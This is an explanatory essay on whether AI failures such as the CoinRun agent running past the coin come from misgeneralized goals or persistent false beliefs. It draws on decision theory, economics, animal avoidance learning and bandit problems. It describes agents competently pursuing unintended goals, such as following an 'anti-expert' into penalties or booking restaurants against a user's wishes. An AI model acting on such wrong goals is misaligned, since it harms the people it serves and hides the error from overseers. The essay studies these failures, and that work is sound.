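# Persistent false beliefs that act like misgeneralized goals

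## What is the difference between a false belief and a misgeneralized goal?

A misgeneralized goal is a goal that matched the intended one during an AI system's training but differs from it in new situations, even though the system stays competent. A persistent false belief is a false belief that the system's own experience does not correct. Either can make a system do the wrong thing consistently and competently, and an outside observer may be unable to tell which is responsible. The standard example comes from a video game, and the researchers who produced it described it as a wrong goal.

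### The agent that ran past the coin

In the game CoinRun, a character starts at the far left of a level and has to get past obstacles and monsters to a single coin at the far right. *Quantifying Generalization in Reinforcement Learning* (2018) introduced the game to measure how well trained agents handle levels they have never seen. The agents learn by reinforcement learning, in which a program acts and receives a number called the reward, and a training procedure adjusts the program towards behavior that earns more reward. Only the coin earns reward. A level ends when the agent takes the coin, dies, or uses up 1,000 time steps.

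Koch, Langosco and colleagues (2021), in *Objective Robustness in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, trained an agent on 100,000 levels of this kind for 200 million time steps, then ran it in levels with the coin in a random but reachable place. The agent still cleared the obstacles and dodged the monsters, but it generally ignored the coin. Sometimes it ran into the coin by accident, and often it missed it and carried on to the end of the level. Later work cites a revised version of the paper from 2022, with Langosco as first author.

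How often the agent gets the coin can be a misleading measure of whether it is pursuing the coin. Armstrong, Maranhão and colleagues (2023), in *CoinRun*, repeated the experiment on 50,000 levels with moved coins, and their agent took the coin in 59.13% of them. A crude baseline program that picks at random between moving right, right and up, and right and down took it in 55.50%. So most of the coins were on the way, and the remaining 3.63 points could come from the trained agent's skill at not dying or getting stuck. (Their scoring differs from that of the original paper, so the two sets of percentages are not comparable.) Armstrong's team was presenting its company's own algorithm as the cure, so it had some interest in the standard agent doing badly. But Shah, Varma and colleagues (2022) reached the same conclusion in *Goal Misgeneralization*, a paper from DeepMind. They made the coin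 invisible, and the agent's average reward over 1,000 episodes hardly changed.

The failure is also easy to prevent if the developer knows what to vary. Koch and colleagues trained further agents with the coin placed randomly in 2, 3, 6 or 11 percent of the training levels. Agents trained on more of these levels skipped the coin less often at test time, and even 2 percent made a large difference. In the replication by Shah and colleagues, varying the coin's position within the rightmost fifth of the level was enough for the agent to find coins anywhere.

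There are two ways to describe the original agent. It may want to reach the right end of the level, in which case its goal is wrong and all its beliefs may be true. Or it may want reward and believe that the right end still brings it. In that case it has an outdated belief, one that was true in training but is false in its current situation. The right end was a cue, an observable feature that accompanied reward in training, and the agent still trusts it. Both descriptions predict that the agent will run to the right, and under conditions that can be stated exactly, they predict the same actions in every situation.

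Armstrong and colleagues designed an agent that nearly fits the second description. Their program uses unrewarded footage from the new levels to form two candidate reward functions, one for reaching the right end and one for touching the coin. A person then provides one bit of information by choosing between two pictures, and the agent trains for another 100,000 steps on the chosen reward function. It then takes the coin in 71.70% of levels. An agent like this is unsure what brings reward, and the missing fact directs it to the right goal. The standard agent has no such pair of hypotheses, so it has nothing obvious that the missing fact could change.

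### What running past a visible coin shows

It shows that the coin's position does not guide the agent in these levels, and that the agent can still move through them skillfully after the change. It does not show that the agent sees the coin, knows that coins are rewarded, and prefers the wall, because "visible" here means visible to a person watching the screen. *Getting By Goal Misgeneralization With a Little Help From a Mentor* (Trinh and Nguyen, 2024) studied CoinRun agents that could ask a supervisor for help. Methods that relied on the agent's internal state asked for help only after the mistake had happened, and on further investigation that state did not seem to represent the coin at all. If that is right, the agent has no belief about the coin, true or false, and passing it by does not reveal a preference.

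Nor does the run show that the agent stuck to its course in the face of evidence. Armstrong and colleagues describe their agent jumping against the right-hand wall forever with the coin in plain view behind it. A person who believed that the wall paid would give up after a few jumps. The network that Koch and colleagues used had no memory and chose each action from the current frame alone, so there was nowhere in it for a failed jump to leave a trace. Persistence of that sort fits a false belief as well as it fits a wrong goal. (Memory by itself is no cure: the DeepMind replication used a network with a memory component and found the same behaviour.)

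One part of the agent looks like a belief about reward. The agent is trained using an "actor" that picks the actions and a "critic" that estimates how much reward is still to come, and the critic's estimates guide the actor's training. Koch and colleagues compared the critic's output on 950 images from different stages of levels, with and without a coin in view. The estimate was much higher at the end of the level than elsewhere, and the coin made no discernible difference. The estimate is therefore false in levels where the coin is not at the end.

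But the critic's false estimate does not control the agent's movement. When the researchers next made the end wall permeable, the critic's estimate peaked just before the wall, so an actor that followed the critic would have stopped there or come back. Instead, the agent ran through the wall all 114 times it reached it. This rules out one belief-based explanation, that the critic holds the belief and the actor acts on it. The result is still consistent with both "the agent believes that moving right brings reward" and "the agent wants to move right". The experiment showed that either description should refer to the direction of travel rather than the end of the level, but it did not show which description is correct.

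### What counts as goal misgeneralization

A distribution shift is a change between the situations a system was trained on and those it later faces. Moving the coin is one. Koch and colleagues define their failure in terms of such a shift. Let *R* be the reward the agent trained on. If the agent earns little of *R* after the shift, because it still acts capably yet appears to optimize some other objective *R′*, then the failure has occurred, and *R′* is the agent's "behavioral objective". They first called it an objective robustness failure and took over the name "goal misgeneralization" at the suggestion of Rohin Shah. Armstrong and colleagues put the same idea in terms of policies, a policy being a rule from situations to actions. Write π for the agent's policy and π(*R*) for a policy that maximizes *R*. Then:

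- on the training levels, π ≈ π(*R′*) ≈ π(*R*);
- on the test levels, π ≈ π(*R′*), and π(*R*) is something else.

Nothing in the training levels favours *R* over *R′*, so which one the agent learns depends on which is easier to learn with the method used. Koch's team guess that the agent learned "move right" because it is such a simple pattern of action.

The definition needs a criterion for when an agent has an objective. Otherwise one could say that a broken agent's goal is to do whatever it does. The 2021 paper borrows the "intentional stance" from the philosopher Daniel Dennett: a system has a goal if describing it as pursuing that goal helps to predict what it does. The 2022 revision adds a calculation that compares how likely a path is if it came from an agent heading for some goal square with how likely it is if it came from a "device", a fixed table that maps local observations to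 moves. The probability that an agent produced the path is 0.9999 for one that goes efficiently to the wrong square and 0.0674 for one that wanders after the starting point changes. The researchers constructed these paths by hand in a small grid, so the calculation shows that the definition sorts clear cases correctly. They say the calculation quickly becomes intractable in larger environments.

Shah and colleagues give a broader definition that does not need reinforcement learning. A model is capable of a task in some setting if it can be quickly tuned to do the task well there. Its behaviour is consistent with a goal if, without any tuning, that behaviour can be viewed as doing the task well. Goal misgeneralization occurs when, in the test setting, the model has the capabilities that the intended goal requires, but its behaviour is inconsistent with that goal and consistent with another.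 This definition adds the requirement that the model could have achieved the intended goal, which excludes agents that miss the coin because they cannot reach it. In one example, Shah and colleagues prompted the language model Gopher with ten worked dialogues, each about an arithmetic expression with two unknowns. When they then gave it 6 + 2, which has no unknowns, it asked the user "What's 6?" before answering.

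The definition "does not require that the model has an internal representation of a goal", so it can be applied to a neural network, but it can't be used to tell whether the error lies in a goal or in a belief. It covers both an agent that runs to the right because it falsely expects reward there and one that runs to the right for its own sake. A commenter on the essay *Misgeneralization as a misnomer* defends the term on roughly these grounds, arguing that an observer ascribes the misgeneralized goal to the system in order to predict it, and that several such goals fitted the CoinRun agent in training.

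### Competence, and what it leaves open

These failures differ from an ordinary malfunction, in which a system loses its skills. Shah and colleagues show both kinds of failure in one agent, which had to visit coloured spheres in a hidden order and learned in training to follow an expert partner that knew the order. When they flipped the agent's view upside down, it got stuck near the edge of the map and did nothing coherent. When they replaced the expert with an "anti-expert" that always visited the spheres in a wrong order, the agent followed it, skilfully avoiding every obstacle, and collected repeated penalties, scoring far below a random policy. An incompetent system does damage only by accident, but a system that keeps its skills and applies them to the wrong thing can do arbitrarily badly, and it gets more dangerous as its skills improve.

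An agent with a misgeneralized goal still acts competently, which distinguishes it from one that has broken down, but an agent with a false belief can also act competently. For example, someone with last year's timetable can walk efficiently to the wrong platform. The sphere agent kept following its partner even though it received its penalties as an observation, and so had evidence that the partner was a bad guide. One may say that the agent wants to follow its partner, or that it wants the reward and has a persistent false belief that the partner knows the way.

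A hypothetical case from the same paper illustrates the difference. An AI system schedules Alice's social life, and before the COVID-19 pandemic it always books restaurants, which she likes. During the pandemic, Alice would prefer video calls, but the system still books a restaurant. In the paper's version, the system knows what she prefers, so the fault is in its goal. If the system instead aimed at whatever Alice prefers but didn't know about the pandemic, it would book the same table because of an outdated belief, which Alice should be able to correct with one sentence.

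The CoinRun agent in these older experiments took about 30 hours to train on a single graphics processor. The researchers designed the test levels to bring out the failure, so the failure rates are weak evidence of how often it arises on its own. Shah and colleagues make the same point about many of their own examples. Later work has mostly made the method more rigorous. For instance, *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret* (2025) scores its agents on both the true goal and the suspected substitute, to check that a low score comes from pursuing the wrong goal rather than from incompetence. Research on small agents continues in papers such as *Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning* (2026).

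### Belief and goal as roles

Saying that such a system "believes" or "wants" something describes the role a state plays in producing its actions. A belief is what the system takes to be true, and it can be identified by how it affects the choice of actions and how it responds to evidence. A goal is what the system's actions are chosen to bring about, given its beliefs. Reward is a number assigned by the training process, and is neither a belief nor a goal. Whether a trained system's goal is related to reward is an open question in each case.

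*Grounding Language about Belief in a Bayesian Theory-of-Mind* (2024) models the connection. An agent with goal *g* and belief *b* estimates, for each action *a*, the cost *Q* of the best plan that starts with *a* and reaches *g*, assuming the world is as *b* describes it. The agent then chooses each action with probability proportional to exp(−β*Q*), so it favours lower-cost actions, and β measures how reliably it picks the best one. If *b* is false, the model produces behaviour that would be sensible if *b* were true. Because *b* and *g* affect the action only through *Q*, an observer who sees only actions has to infer both the belief and the goal from that one quantity.

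This view reaches its limit with the CoinRun network, which turns pixels into button presses. Nobody has found a list of beliefs or a slot that holds a goal in it, and it may contain neither. *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs* (2025) notes that many different attributions of belief can yield the same predictions in every situation we care about, and that there may be no "ground truth" about which is correct. The paper's example is a man who reaches his office without his keycard and could be said to believe either that he left it at home or that he left it on the bed. We can at least make safe guesses about what animals are after, such as food, but even that is uncertain for language models. So whether a system has a false belief or a misgeneralized goal has a definite answer only insofar as the answer makes a difference to what happens, such as whether the system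 changes course when it gets the missing fact. There may be no answer for an agent that can't take in new facts, like the one jumping at the wall.

The difference matters because people widely expect AI systems to correct their false beliefs as the systems improve, but have no similar reason to expect them to correct wrong goals. *Misgeneralization as a misnomer* grants that a system capable enough to transform the world will probably work out what humans mean by "happiness", but the difficulty is making it care.

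## When does a false belief act exactly like a wrong goal?

An agent that weighs its options multiplies how probable it thinks each state of the world is by how much it values what an action would bring about in that state. Its choices depend only on these products, and different pairs of probability and value can have the same product. So a false belief acts exactly like a wrong goal when an agent with correct beliefs and a wrong goal would arrive at the same products.

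### Moving the error from belief to goal

Let *s* be a possible state of the world and *a* an action. The agent's prior *p*(*s*) is the probability it gives to *s* before new evidence arrives, and its utility *u*(*s*,*a*) is the value it puts on doing *a* in state *s*. The agent scores each action by adding up *p*(*s*) × *u*(*s*,*a*) over all the states, and takes the action with the highest score.

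Now take any other prior *q* that gives every state some probability, and define a new utility:

*v*(*s*,*a*) = *u*(*s*,*a*) × *p*(*s*) / *q*(*s*)

Suppose one agent has prior *p* and utility *u*(*s*,*a*) for action *a* in state *s*, and a second has prior *q* and utility *v*(*s*,*a*) = *p*(*s*) × *u*(*s*,*a*) / *q*(*s*). The second agent scores an action by summing *q*(*s*) × *v*(*s*,*a*) over all states. The *q*(*s*) cancels, which leaves *p*(*s*) × *u*(*s*,*a*), so both agents give every action the same score. *Belief identification with state-dependent utilities* (Tsakas, 2022) uses this rescaling to show that even a complete record of someone's choices between bets does not reveal what they believe. If *u* is the intended goal, *q* is accurate and *p* is wrong, the first agent has the intended goal and a false belief, while the second has a true belief and a distorted goal.

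One might expect evidence to separate them, but it doesn't. Write *L*(*e*|*s*) for the likelihood, meaning how probable the evidence *e* is if *s* is the true state. By Bayes' rule, each agent multiplies its prior for each state by that state's likelihood, then divides by whatever total makes the probabilities add up to one. Call the totals *P*(*e*) and *Q*(*e*). The scores are now:

- for the agent with *p* and *u*, the sum of *p*(*s*) × *L*(*e*|*s*) × *u*(*s*,*a*), divided by *P*(*e*);
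- for the agent with *q* and *v*, the same sum divided by *Q*(*e*).

Dividing every action's score by the same positive constant does not change which action scores highest. This holds for each new piece of evidence, so the agents keep acting alike as long as they see the same evidence and agree on how likely it is in each state.

### The sign and the lever

Suppose a sign marked the reward throughout an agent's training. In state R, it still marks the reward. In state N, the reward has moved to a lever. The actual state is N. The agent can follow the sign or pull the lever. It gets a reward of 1 for the right action and 0 for the wrong one.

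Agent A wants the reward and believes the sign, with *p*(R) = 0.9. It scores the sign at 0.9 and the lever at 0.1, so it follows the sign. Agent B has *q*(R) = 0.1, so it correctly assigns 90 percent probability to the reward having moved. But B values a reward at the sign at 9 and a reward at the lever at 1/9. It scores the sign at 0.1 × 9 = 0.9 and the lever at 0.9 × 1/9 = 0.1, the same scores as A. B therefore also follows the sign, because it values a reward there 81 times as much as a reward at the lever.

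Both agents then get evidence that favours N with a likelihood ratio of 20:1, so it is 20 times more probable if N is true than if R is. Before dividing by a constant, the score for the sign stays at 0.9 and the score for the lever rises to 0.1 × 20 = 2.0, so both agents switch to the lever. They still disagree about the facts, since A now gives R a probability of 31 percent and B gives it about half a percent. But both switch whenever the evidence for N is stronger than 9:1, and neither does if it is weaker.

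A and B can still act differently when they have to pay for information. Suppose that after the 20:1 evidence, somebody offers to reveal the true state for a fee that lowers each agent's utility by 0.15 in either state. Knowing the state raises A's expected score from 0.69 to 1, so A pays. It raises B's only from 0.110 to 0.160, so B declines. An exact twin of A would have to dislike the fee nine times as much in R and one ninth as much in N. Such a twin always exists in theory, but an agent that dislikes the fee equally in both states would not match A exactly.

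The derivation also assumes that the agent cannot influence the state. If the agents could choose where the reward will be, A would be indifferent, since it can earn 1 in either place, and B would put it at the sign. So B, unlike A, has a reason to interfere with the world. Economists have used this difference to measure beliefs. They call this the moral hazard approach, and Tsakas traces it to work by Jacques Drèze in 1961.

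### Three agents that never switch

Agent C values following the sign for its own sake. It scores the sign at 1 and the lever at 0 in both states, so its beliefs about the reward don't affect what it does.

Agent D wants the reward, as A does, but has *p*(R) = 1. Its score for the lever starts at zero, so multiplying it by 20 leaves it at zero. This is the limiting case of a dogmatic prior, a prior so extreme that no evidence the agent will gather changes what it does. A less extreme prior can have the same effect in practice. If *p*(R) = 0.999999, ten observations that each favour N by 2:1 are far too few to change what the agent does.

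Agent E has the same prior and utilities as A, but its actions never produce evidence about the lever. Following the sign doesn't show what the lever would have yielded, and E never sees its own score. E would switch as readily as A if it saw such evidence.

| Agent | Probability of R at the start | What it values | What happens as evidence for N comes in |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.9 | the reward, equally in both places | switches once the evidence passes 9:1 |
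| B | 0.1 | the reward, 81 times as much at the sign | switches once the evidence passes 9:1 |
| C | any | following the sign | keeps following the sign |
| D | 1 | the reward, equally in both places | keeps following the sign |
| E | 0.9 | the reward, equally in both places | never receives the evidence, and keeps following the sign |

A and B go wrong because they give the states the wrong weights. Evidence outweighs this kind of error fairly quickly. If each observation favours N by 2:1, it doubles the lever's score relative to the sign's, and A and B switch after four observations. An agent that started with the weights at a million to one would switch after twenty. This holds whether the wrong weight is in the agent's belief or in its goal. Evidence therefore corrects B's behaviour even though B's goal is distorted, contrary to the common assumption that evidence repairs beliefs and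 leaves goals alone.

C's error is different because C ranks the two actions wrongly within the true state. Evidence can make N count for more and more, but when N counts for everything C still prefers the sign. No false belief of A's kind can imitate that indefinitely, since a probability can shrink or stretch the stakes in a state but cannot turn them upside down. In general, a false belief can stand in for a distorted goal if the distortion multiplies all the stakes within each state by a positive number. (Adding the same amount to every action's value within a state is harmless too, because it changes no comparison.)

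D is the awkward case because its goal is right, yet its belief never improves. D also has a twin with a true belief. With *q*(N) = 0.9, the formula gives the twin zero utility for every outcome in N, so the twin is fairly sure that the reward has moved but does not care what happens if it has. Both keep following the sign through any evidence that leaves R possible. An error that gives a state zero weight is therefore as permanent in a belief as in a goal.

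Three questions help predict whether an agent will correct itself: does it give the true state any weight, would it choose correctly if it were sure of that state, and will the evidence ever reach it? These are better first questions than whether the agent has a false belief or a wrong goal. For A and B, the answer to all three is yes, while for C, D and E, the answer to one of them is no. Watching the agents follow the sign does not reveal which answer is no, so a developer who wants to know has to intervene.

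### What economists found when they tried to measure beliefs

The problem is older than machine learning. The statistician Leonard Savage worked out how to infer a person's probabilities from the bets they accept. His method assumes that money is worth the same to the bettor however things turn out. When it isn't (economists call this state-dependent utility), the bets are misleading evidence of what the bettor believes. Aumann raised this issue with Savage privately in *Letter from Robert Aumann to Leonard Savage, 8 January 1971* (1987), which Drèze printed as an appendix to one of his own essays. The correspondence gave decision theorists the case of a Mr Smith, whose wife needs an operation that will either cure or kill her.

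Baccelli (2015), in *Do bets reveal beliefs?*, works through four ways in which Mr Smith might react to her death. In each he fixes Mr Smith's real probabilities in advance and checks whether the bets would reveal them:

- A downhearted Mr Smith would enjoy any sum of money half as much. If he thinks her chances are even, he bets like a man who values money equally in both cases and puts her chances at two in three. He is in agent B's position.
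- A devastated Mr Smith would not care about money at all. He bets as if he thought her death impossible, though he gives it a probability of one half. This is D's twin, and Baccelli has names for the two readings: the event may be "cognitively null", because the agent gives it no probability, or "conatively null", because nothing in it matters to the agent.
- An ascetic Mr Smith would rather have less money than more. No set of probabilities fits his bets, so an observer at least finds out that something is wrong. His preferences turn upside down in one state, as C's do.
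- A cautious Mr Smith would take fewer risks. He gives himself away too, because the odds he accepts shift with the size of the stakes.

Baccelli concludes that we can safely infer from such bets only that a person gives some probability to any event that makes a difference to their choices. The bets aren't enough evidence even to tell which of two events the person thinks is more likely.

Tsakas gives an example with the same numbers as agent B. A woman gives her paralysed husband a 10 percent chance of recovering within the year. An insurer offers a policy that pays her 100,000 dollars if he stays paralysed, and she will pay at most 10,000 for it. An observer who assumes that a dollar is worth the same to her either way infers that she puts his chance of recovery at 90 percent. In fact she values a dollar 81 times as much if he recovers and they can spend it together. Paying her for an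 accurate forecast does not reveal her belief either. Under a standard scheme, which reduces her payment by the square of her error, her best report is also 90 percent.

Some theorists replied early on that none of this matters, because every way of splitting the product predicts the same choices. That is a fair answer if the only aim is to predict those choices, but Tsakas points out that people often want to know a belief for another purpose. For example, the husband's employer might extend his contract only if his chance of recovery is above 80 percent, and use the wife's opinion as a guide. Savage granted that the problem was serious, and told Aumann that he was "willing to live with it until something better comes along".

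Several better methods now exist, and each adds information that ordinary choices lack. One, which Baccelli discusses at length and credits to Edi Karni and David Schmeidler, is to ask what the agent would choose if the probabilities were given. If agents A and B are told to suppose that R and N are equally likely, A becomes indifferent, at 0.5 against 0.5, while B strongly prefers the sign, at 4.5 against 0.056. Evidence could not separate the agents because it multiplies the prior each already has, whereas a stipulated probability replaces that prior. The drawback, in Baccelli's view, is that such preferences are hypothetical and go beyond anything the agent actually chooses. Tsakas also lists a 1990 proposal by Schervish, Seidenfeld and Kadane, in which the agent compares gambles that pay out in different states.

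Tsakas's own method still uses real bets, but on a different question. Suppose the husband enters a drug trial with a 50 percent chance of getting a placebo. Once his wife knows whether he has recovered, she has no stake in which pill he took, so her bets about the pill reflect what she believes. Say she puts the chance that he had the placebo at 20 percent if he recovers and at 60 percent if he doesn't. These average out to the known 50 percent only if she puts his overall chance of recovering in the trial at 25 percent. Her real belief about his chance of recovering on the placebo is then 0.2 × 0.25 / 0.5, or 10 percent. The method needs her to accept the 50 percent figure and to be indifferent about the pill, and Tsakas grants that her betting cannot confirm the indifference. He claims that an experimenter can usually find some side question for which it is plausible. Baccelli (2019),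 in *The Problem of State-Dependent Utility*, is more hopeful than most of this literature and maintains that the problem may be soluble even where the agent has no influence over the outcome.

### Inferring a goal from everything an agent does

So far both agents have been perfectly rational, and only their beliefs and goals could vary. The ambiguity becomes much worse if their reasoning can also be faulty. Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, study an AI system that tries to work out what a person wants from what the person does. They model the person as a reward function, which represents what the person wants, and a "planner", which turns the reward function into behaviour. The planner contains all biases and mistakes, so it would also contain any false beliefs.

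They then prove that any behaviour is compatible with any reward function, because one can always choose a planner that produces that behaviour whatever reward it receives. More observation cannot help, because the result holds even if the observer knows how the world works and what the person would do in every situation. An AI system that acts on a reward function inferred this way cannot rule out a loss at least half as large as the worst possible loss.

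McGregor, timorl and Virgo (2025) take the opposite approach in *Formalising the intentional stance 1*. They keep the agent rational and let its goal and its beliefs about the world vary together. They define a teleo-environment as an imagined environment with a success signal that the agent cannot see. An observer may attribute a teleo-environment to a system if the system's behaviour is the best way to achieve success at least once in that environment. The observer therefore attributes a goal and a belief together, and McGregor and colleagues say that the two cannot easily be separated.

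An example from McGregor and colleagues shows how the same fact can be placed in either an agent's beliefs or its goal. On the first step, the agent either succeeds and enters environment X, or fails and enters environment Y. It cannot sense which one it is in. Action A brings success in X, and action B brings it in Y. The agent reaches X 90 percent of the time, yet it should always take action B, because in X it has already succeeded and has nothing left to gain. An observer can say that the agent has come to believe it is in Y, or that it knows X is far likelier but no longer cares what happens there. The first description builds "I have not succeeded yet" into the way the agent's beliefs change, and the second builds "only the first success counts" into its goal. McGregor and colleagues prove that both kinds of description remain available as the agent takes in new information.

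McGregor and colleagues also prove that every deterministic system is the unique best solution to some teleo-environment. We can therefore always describe such a system as believing that acting any other way would make success impossible. Under that description, agent C has a false belief after all: that touching the lever would make success impossible. They doubt that such a description would ever be useful, but their framework does not yet provide a way to rank it below a better one.

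### Whether simplicity breaks the tie

It is natural to prefer the simplest account. A's values are 1 and 0, while B needs 9 and 1/9, so A looks like the more sensible explanation of their shared behaviour.

Armstrong and Mindermann tested this idea in general form, measuring the complexity of an account by the length of the shortest program that produces it. They show that three absurd accounts are among the shortest for any behaviour: the person wants nothing and simply behaves this way; the person wants to do exactly what they do, and does it; or the person wants to avoid doing exactly that, and always picks the worst option. Each needs only a few lines beyond those that describe the behaviour. Any sensible account also has a counterpart of about the same length, in which the person wants the exact opposite and always picks the worst option for getting it.

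These results hold for programming languages that can express a few basic operations briefly, though someone could design a language in which they fail. Armstrong and Mindermann also conjecture that the sensible account is more complex than the absurd ones, and they support this mostly with qualitative arguments about how intricate human biases are. Even without the conjecture, the proven results cause a problem here. Agent C has the kind of goal described by "it wants to do what it does", so always choosing the shortest account would mean classifying every agent as C, including agents that were about to change course.

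Simplicity is a stronger argument when the choice is only between A and B, since both readings are reasonable and one has simpler numbers. Baccelli is unconvinced even there. He argues that simplicity is most convincing as a reason to keep an assumption that a theory badly needs but that the data give reason to doubt. The assumption that the agent cares equally about all states doesn't fit that description, because the data are the same with or without it and insurance economics works well without it. The example of the paralysed man's wife shows that the simpler numbers can also be false. People mostly agree when they judge one another's motives, and Armstrong and Mindermann infer that they must share assumptions about what people want and how they go wrong, which nobody could have learned from behaviour alone. Nobody knows whether such assumptions carry over to a trained network.

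### Whether looking inside breaks the tie

The results above are about outward behaviour. An AI system has an inside that its developers can open, so the tie might break there.

McGregor and colleagues would resist that wording. They hold that the same behaviour can be explained by a system's mechanism or in terms of its goals and beliefs, and that these explanations do not compete. When they attribute a belief to a system, they do not claim that the system reasons with it. They note that research on the free energy principle, a theory in neuroscience, by contrast looks at internal states and tends to seek one privileged set of beliefs for each system.

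Whether inspection helps depends on how the machine does the multiplication. A machine could store just two numbers, 0.9 for the sign and 0.1 for the lever, multiply them by the likelihoods as evidence comes in, and act on the larger result. It would behave as both A and B do. Inspecting it would not show whether the 0.9 is a probability or a value, because the machine stores only the product and there is no further fact to find. Training that rewards only the right actions creates no pressure toward anything more elaborate.

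A false belief can sometimes be distinguished from a wrong goal if the machine also predicts what it will see. Suppose the 20:1 evidence is certain to appear if N is true and has a 5 percent chance of appearing if R is. Agent A then gives a 14.5 percent probability of seeing it, and agent B gives 90.5 percent. These totals, *P*(*e*) and *Q*(*e*), cancel out in the comparison between actions, so they don't affect the agents' choices between the sign and the lever. If a system stores such an expectation and uses the same number to choose its actions, then that number is its belief, and whatever else goes into the product belongs to its goal. A language model is a better candidate for this than the CoinRun agent because its training consists largely of prediction, but an investigator would still have to show that the model uses the same number to predict and to act.

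## How can a false belief survive in an agent that keeps learning?

An agent's actions partly determine what evidence it sees. In the simplest case, Agent E followed the sign and so never learned what reward the lever would have given. A false belief can lead an agent to avoid the one observation that would refute it, and the belief then persists however well the agent reasons. Psychologists found this pattern in animals long before anyone worried about it in machines.

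### Avoidance

The review *Avoidance learning* describes a 1953 experiment by Solomon, Kamin and Wynne in which dogs learned to jump across a barrier when a buzzer sounded, because a shock had followed the buzzer before. The experimenters then turned the shock off permanently but kept sounding the buzzer, and the dogs went on jumping long afterward.

A dog that jumps every time gets no evidence that the shock has stopped, because no shock follows a jump whether jumping prevents the shock or it is off. The likelihood ratio between the two possibilities is 1:1, so even a perfect reasoner would learn nothing from ten thousand jumps, but it would learn a great deal from staying put once.

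That reading assumes the dogs expected a shock, which they may not have. The review cites the experiment as evidence against the theory that fear drives avoidance, because the dogs kept jumping even though hearing the buzzer without a shock usually reduces fear. Perhaps the dogs no longer expected anything and jumped out of habit, which would make them more like agent C than agent E. One way to find out is to block the response, so that the animal has to sit through the signal and can learn that no shock follows.

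In *Prolonged avoidance training exacerbates OCD-like behaviors in a rodent model*, rats learned to escape a shock, announced by a tone, by moving to a platform. After 8 or 20 days of training, the experimenters blocked the platform with a plexiglass barrier and played the tone without shocks for four days. Both groups froze equally at first, but the rats with 20 days of training lost their fear more slowly, still froze more on the fourth day, and kept avoiding afterwards. So both groups got evidence that the tone no longer predicted a shock, but it had less effect on the rats with longer training. The researchers suggest that losing access to the platform put the 20-day rats into a general state of anxiety, which would make the barrier a poor way to deliver the evidence.

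*A history of avoidance does not impact extinction learning in male rats* tested whether avoidance damages an animal's ability to learn, apart from hiding the evidence. It compared rats that could avoid the shock with "yoked" rats that could not control it. Both groups lost their fear of the signal to a similar degree in all three experiments, two with the platform present and one without it. This is evidence against lasting damage from avoidance itself, but it doesn't show what much longer training would do.

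A false belief can also survive because acting on it has little downside. In *Low-Cost Avoidance Behaviors are Resistant to Fear Extinction in Humans*, people could avert a signalled shock by clicking a button, and clicking had no downside. Simple arithmetic would predict the persistent avoidance that the title reports. Suppose clicking did have a small downside, and a shock were 1,000 times as bad. Clicking would still be worthwhile whenever the probability of a shock was above one in a thousand. Evidence could cut a person's estimate from 90 percent to 1 percent, and the person would still click and so keep missing the evidence that might lower the estimate further.

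### Learning traps in people

People can also miss evidence because they sort their experience too coarsely. Suppose packages are blue or red and square or round, with all four kinds equally common. Opening a blue square package loses 1 point, opening any other kind earns 1, and leaving a package closed earns 0. Somebody who notices only the colour stops opening blue packages after a few losses, and so never discovers that the blue round ones earn a point. They earn 0.5 points per package on average when they could earn 0.75.

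In *The limits of learning*, Rich and Gureckis (2018) call this kind of situation a learning trap. They simulated the trap that selective attention produces, then ran a series of experiments in which people reliably fell into it, even with added measures that should have helped. People who learn the outcomes of only the packages they open tend to settle on one feature, while those who learn every outcome tend to use both. Selective attention normally helps people learn in a complicated world, so a designer can't simply remove it.

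### Giving up too early

The trap doesn't need poor attention or a bad memory. An agent can fall into one while doing its statistics perfectly.

Suppose an agent repeatedly chooses between two options. The first gives a reward of 1 with probability 0.5, and the agent knows this. The second gives a reward of 1 with probability 0.8, but the agent doesn't know that and starts from a uniform prior, which treats every probability between 0 and 1 as equally likely. The agent is greedy, meaning it always takes the option that currently looks better, and it breaks ties in favour of the second option.

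After *s* successes and *f* failures, Bayes' rule gives an estimated rate of (*s* + 1) / (*s* + *f* + 2) for the second option. This estimate is at least 0.5 as long as failures don't outnumber successes. Before the first try it is exactly 0.5, so the agent tries the second option. That try fails with probability 0.2, in which case the estimate drops to 1/3 and the agent switches to the first option. Because the agent already knows the first option's rate, further results from that option don't change its estimates, and it never tries the second option again.

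The agent can also win at first and give up later. Let *h* be the probability that failures ever get ahead of successes. Either the first try fails, or it succeeds and the agent's lead has to fall by one twice over:

*h* = 0.2 + 0.8 × *h*²

The solutions are 1 and 0.25, and the right one is 0.25 because successes are more common than failures. (This is the "gambler's ruin" problem, and the answer is 0.2/0.8.) So a quarter of such agents permanently abandon the better option and lose 0.3 per step afterward. The first try alone accounts for 0.20 of the 0.25.

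The agent's inference is exact throughout. After one failure, it still assigns a 25 percent probability to the second option being better, but it never tries that option again. Averaged over all second options that really beat 0.5, the greedy agent abandons about 39 percent.

An agent that plans ahead does better, because it counts what it might learn as part of the value of trying. With a discount factor of 0.95, which makes a reward worth 5 percent less for each step of delay, the agent tries again after one failure because the option might turn out good and yield rewards for a long time. After two failures in a row, it quits. The probability of losing the good option therefore falls from 25 percent to between 4 percent (the chance that the first two tries both fail) and 6.25 percent (the chance that failures ever outnumber successes by two).

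More patience lowers the figure further but does not bring it to zero. For any fixed discount factor below 1, some number *k* of failures in a row makes the agent quit, and such a run happens with probability 0.2 to the power *k*. The same problem arises in pricing. *A two-armed bandit theory of market pricing* (Rothschild, 1974) shows that a seller who chooses optimally among a finite set of prices is not guaranteed to learn the true demand eventually. Some sellers settle on the wrong price for good, and they are right to stop experimenting given what they know.

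*Curiosity Killed or Incapacitated the Cat and the Asymptotically Optimal Agent* (Cohen, Catt and Hutter, 2020) gives an example. One action always gives a reward of 1/2. The agent thinks there is a 50 percent chance that a second action always gives 0; otherwise, it gives 0 until some unknown time and 1 from then on. With a discount factor of 0.9, trying the second action once at the start is worthwhile, because the expected value is at least 0.5875, compared with 0.5 for the safe action. But if the agent tries it at step 100 and gets 0, it then assigns a probability of 102/103 to the second action always giving 0, and the expected value of another try is at most about 0.455. The agent therefore sticks with the safe action, and if the second action starts giving 1 at step 200, it never finds out.

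### A prior that forbids the test

Bad luck led to the false beliefs in those examples, but an agent's prior can also produce one without bad luck. The clearest proof of this concerns an agent with unlimited computing power.

AIXI, which Marcus Hutter introduced in 2000, is a theoretical agent that no real machine can run. It gives a nonzero prior probability to every environment that a computer program could simulate, updates by Bayes' rule and takes the action with the highest expected reward. Leike and Hutter (2015) proved in *Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality* that a bad choice of prior can still make AIXI stick to almost any policy, including a very poor one.

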